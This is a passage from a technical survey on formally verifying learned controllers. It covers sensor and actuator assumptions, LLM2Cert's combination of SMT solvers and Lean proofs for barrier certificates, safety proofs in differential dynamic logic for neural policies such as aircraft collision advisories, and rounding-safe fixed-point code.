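and its oscillations grow by about 22% per step. A verifier can account for a fixed delay if the model includes the previous measurements as extra state variables, but this raises the dimension. A delay that varies needs further treatment, and Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, name timing uncertainty and imperfect perception as practical limits on autonomous systems.

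Actuator limits have to match as well. Chang et al., Zhou et al. and Wu et al. all verified policies for pendulums whose motors could produce up to 8.15 times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Their proofs apply to a weaker motor only if the policy never requests more torque than that motor can deliver, in any state in the guaranteed set.

The proof for the quadrotor with lidar relies on a simplified sensor model. In Yang and colleagues' model, six rays measure the exact distance to flat ground, up to 5 metres. Only the initial conditions are uncertain, so the proof does not cover noisy readings or uneven ground. A margin like the one for learned dynamics can cover such errors if someone can bound them.

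### Rechecking certificates with Lean

An independent check can reduce the dependence on any one program. *LLM2Cert* does this with Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A language model first proposes formulas for the certificate and, if the system has inputs, the policy. The tool turns the candidate into a list of inequalities and tests them at sampled states. Four SMT solvers then have 30 seconds to decide each inequality they can handle. A language model writes a Lean proof for any inequality that the solvers leave undecided or that suits Lean better. It may revise the proof after an error message, but it cannot change the statement being proved. Counterexamples and failed proofs guide the next candidate, and the tool tries at most five candidates.

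In one example, the system is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0,\qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1,$$

with both inputs limited to $[-1,1]$. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around $(2,2)$. The model proposed $u_0 = -x_1/(1+x_1^2)$, $u_1 = -x_2/(1+x_2^2)$ and the barrier $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which must stay at or above zero. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth requires $W$ to increase on the unit circle, where its rate of change is

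$$\dot W = 2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{x_i^2}{1+x_i^2} \;-\; 0.2\,(7-x_1^2)\,x_1x_2 \;+\; 0.4\,x_2^2\,(1+\cos x_1).$$

On the circle, the first term is at least 1, the second is at least $-0.7$ and the last is never negative, so $\dot W \ge 0.3$. One solver timed out on this condition, and Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof. dReal could not check it because the problem gave no finite bounds on the variables, although every state on the circle lies in the box $[-1,1]^2$.

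The full method verified 81 of 105 test systems, 63 of them without feedback. The same process verified 57 systems with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Cao and colleagues then ran each type of checker on the 81 successful certificates, allowing up to 15 minutes per inequality.

| Certificates | SMT solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|
| 41 for polynomial systems | 41 | 30 |
| 40 for other systems | 18 | 34 |

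The comparison uses only certificates that the combined method had already verified, so it shows how the two checkers complement each other but not how often they would succeed on new candidates.

Most of the final results still rely on SMT solvers, which proved 253 of the 296 inequalities. Of the 81 certificates, 52 needed no Lean proof of any inequality. Lean did check the general theorems that connect the conditions to stability and safety. For the steps Lean did not check, one has to trust the solvers and the program that translates each problem into their language. Even with a complete Lean proof, someone must check that the formal statement contains the right equations, because Lean's kernel cannot detect a wrongly copied coefficient.

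Cao and colleagues use explicit formulas, not neural networks, for their certificates and policies. They suggest combining their method with neural certificate synthesis because the older methods verified two systems that theirs did not.

### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic addresses the gap between time steps. It is a formal language for programs that alternate between computer decisions and motion described by differential equations. For example, suppose a robot at distance $p$ from a wall drives towards it at speed $v$ and chooses a new speed at least once every $T$ seconds. It may choose any $v \ge 0$ with $p - Tv \ge 0$. After $t \le T$ seconds, its distance is $p - tv \ge p - Tv \ge 0$, so it never hits the wall between decisions. The same argument applies after each new decision, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

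The rule allows many speeds, and a neural policy only has to choose one of them. For this robot, the verifier must prove $0 \le \pi(p) \le p/T$ for all $p \ge 0$. It doesn't have to simulate the robot's motion, because the proof of the rule already covers that. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) generalize this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a rule already proved safe, for instance with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. An existing tool derives a formula for the allowed actions, and a network verifier checks that the policy satisfies it at every state in an invariant set. These formulas are often nonlinear, but many network verifiers accept only linear ones, so the method approximates the formulas with linear pieces and uses an SMT solver to discard false alarms.

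Their largest test concerned neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU units and is used after one particular previous advisory. For another aircraft in level flight, the method proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each, leaving aside advisories that report no conflict. It found the other six unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to descend after an earlier advisory to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. A partial search of cases where the other aircraft was not in level flight also found counterexamples for the two networks that had been proved safe.

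This method requires a suitable safety rule and an invariant set, but it doesn't require training a certificate. The theorem that transfers the guarantee to the policy also assumes a sound network verifier and exact arithmetic.

The result in the robot example depends heavily on exact arithmetic. When $p = 0$, the only allowed speed is 0, so any error that makes the speed positive causes a collision. Driving more slowly beforehand doesn't help, because repeated errors can still carry the robot to the wall. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, fix this by allowing the robot to reverse. If errors change the speed by at most $\delta$, the robot must choose $v$ with $p - T(v+\delta) \ge 0$, which at the wall means backing away at a speed of at least $\delta$. They found a similar weakness in a cruise-control rule from the 2024 paper and verified a modified version.

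Their method then generates fixed-point code for the policy with a rounding error below the limit that the proof allows. Fixed-point numbers are integers with an implied binary point, so additions in a single format give the same result in any order unless they overflow. For linear systems, *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* includes the controller's finite precision in the counterexample-guided loop itself. The guarantee for the generated code still depends on the network verifier, on the tool that bounds the rounding error, and on the compiler and the chip. It also requires that the differential equations describe the vehicle accurately and that sensor and actuator errors stay within the assumed bounds.
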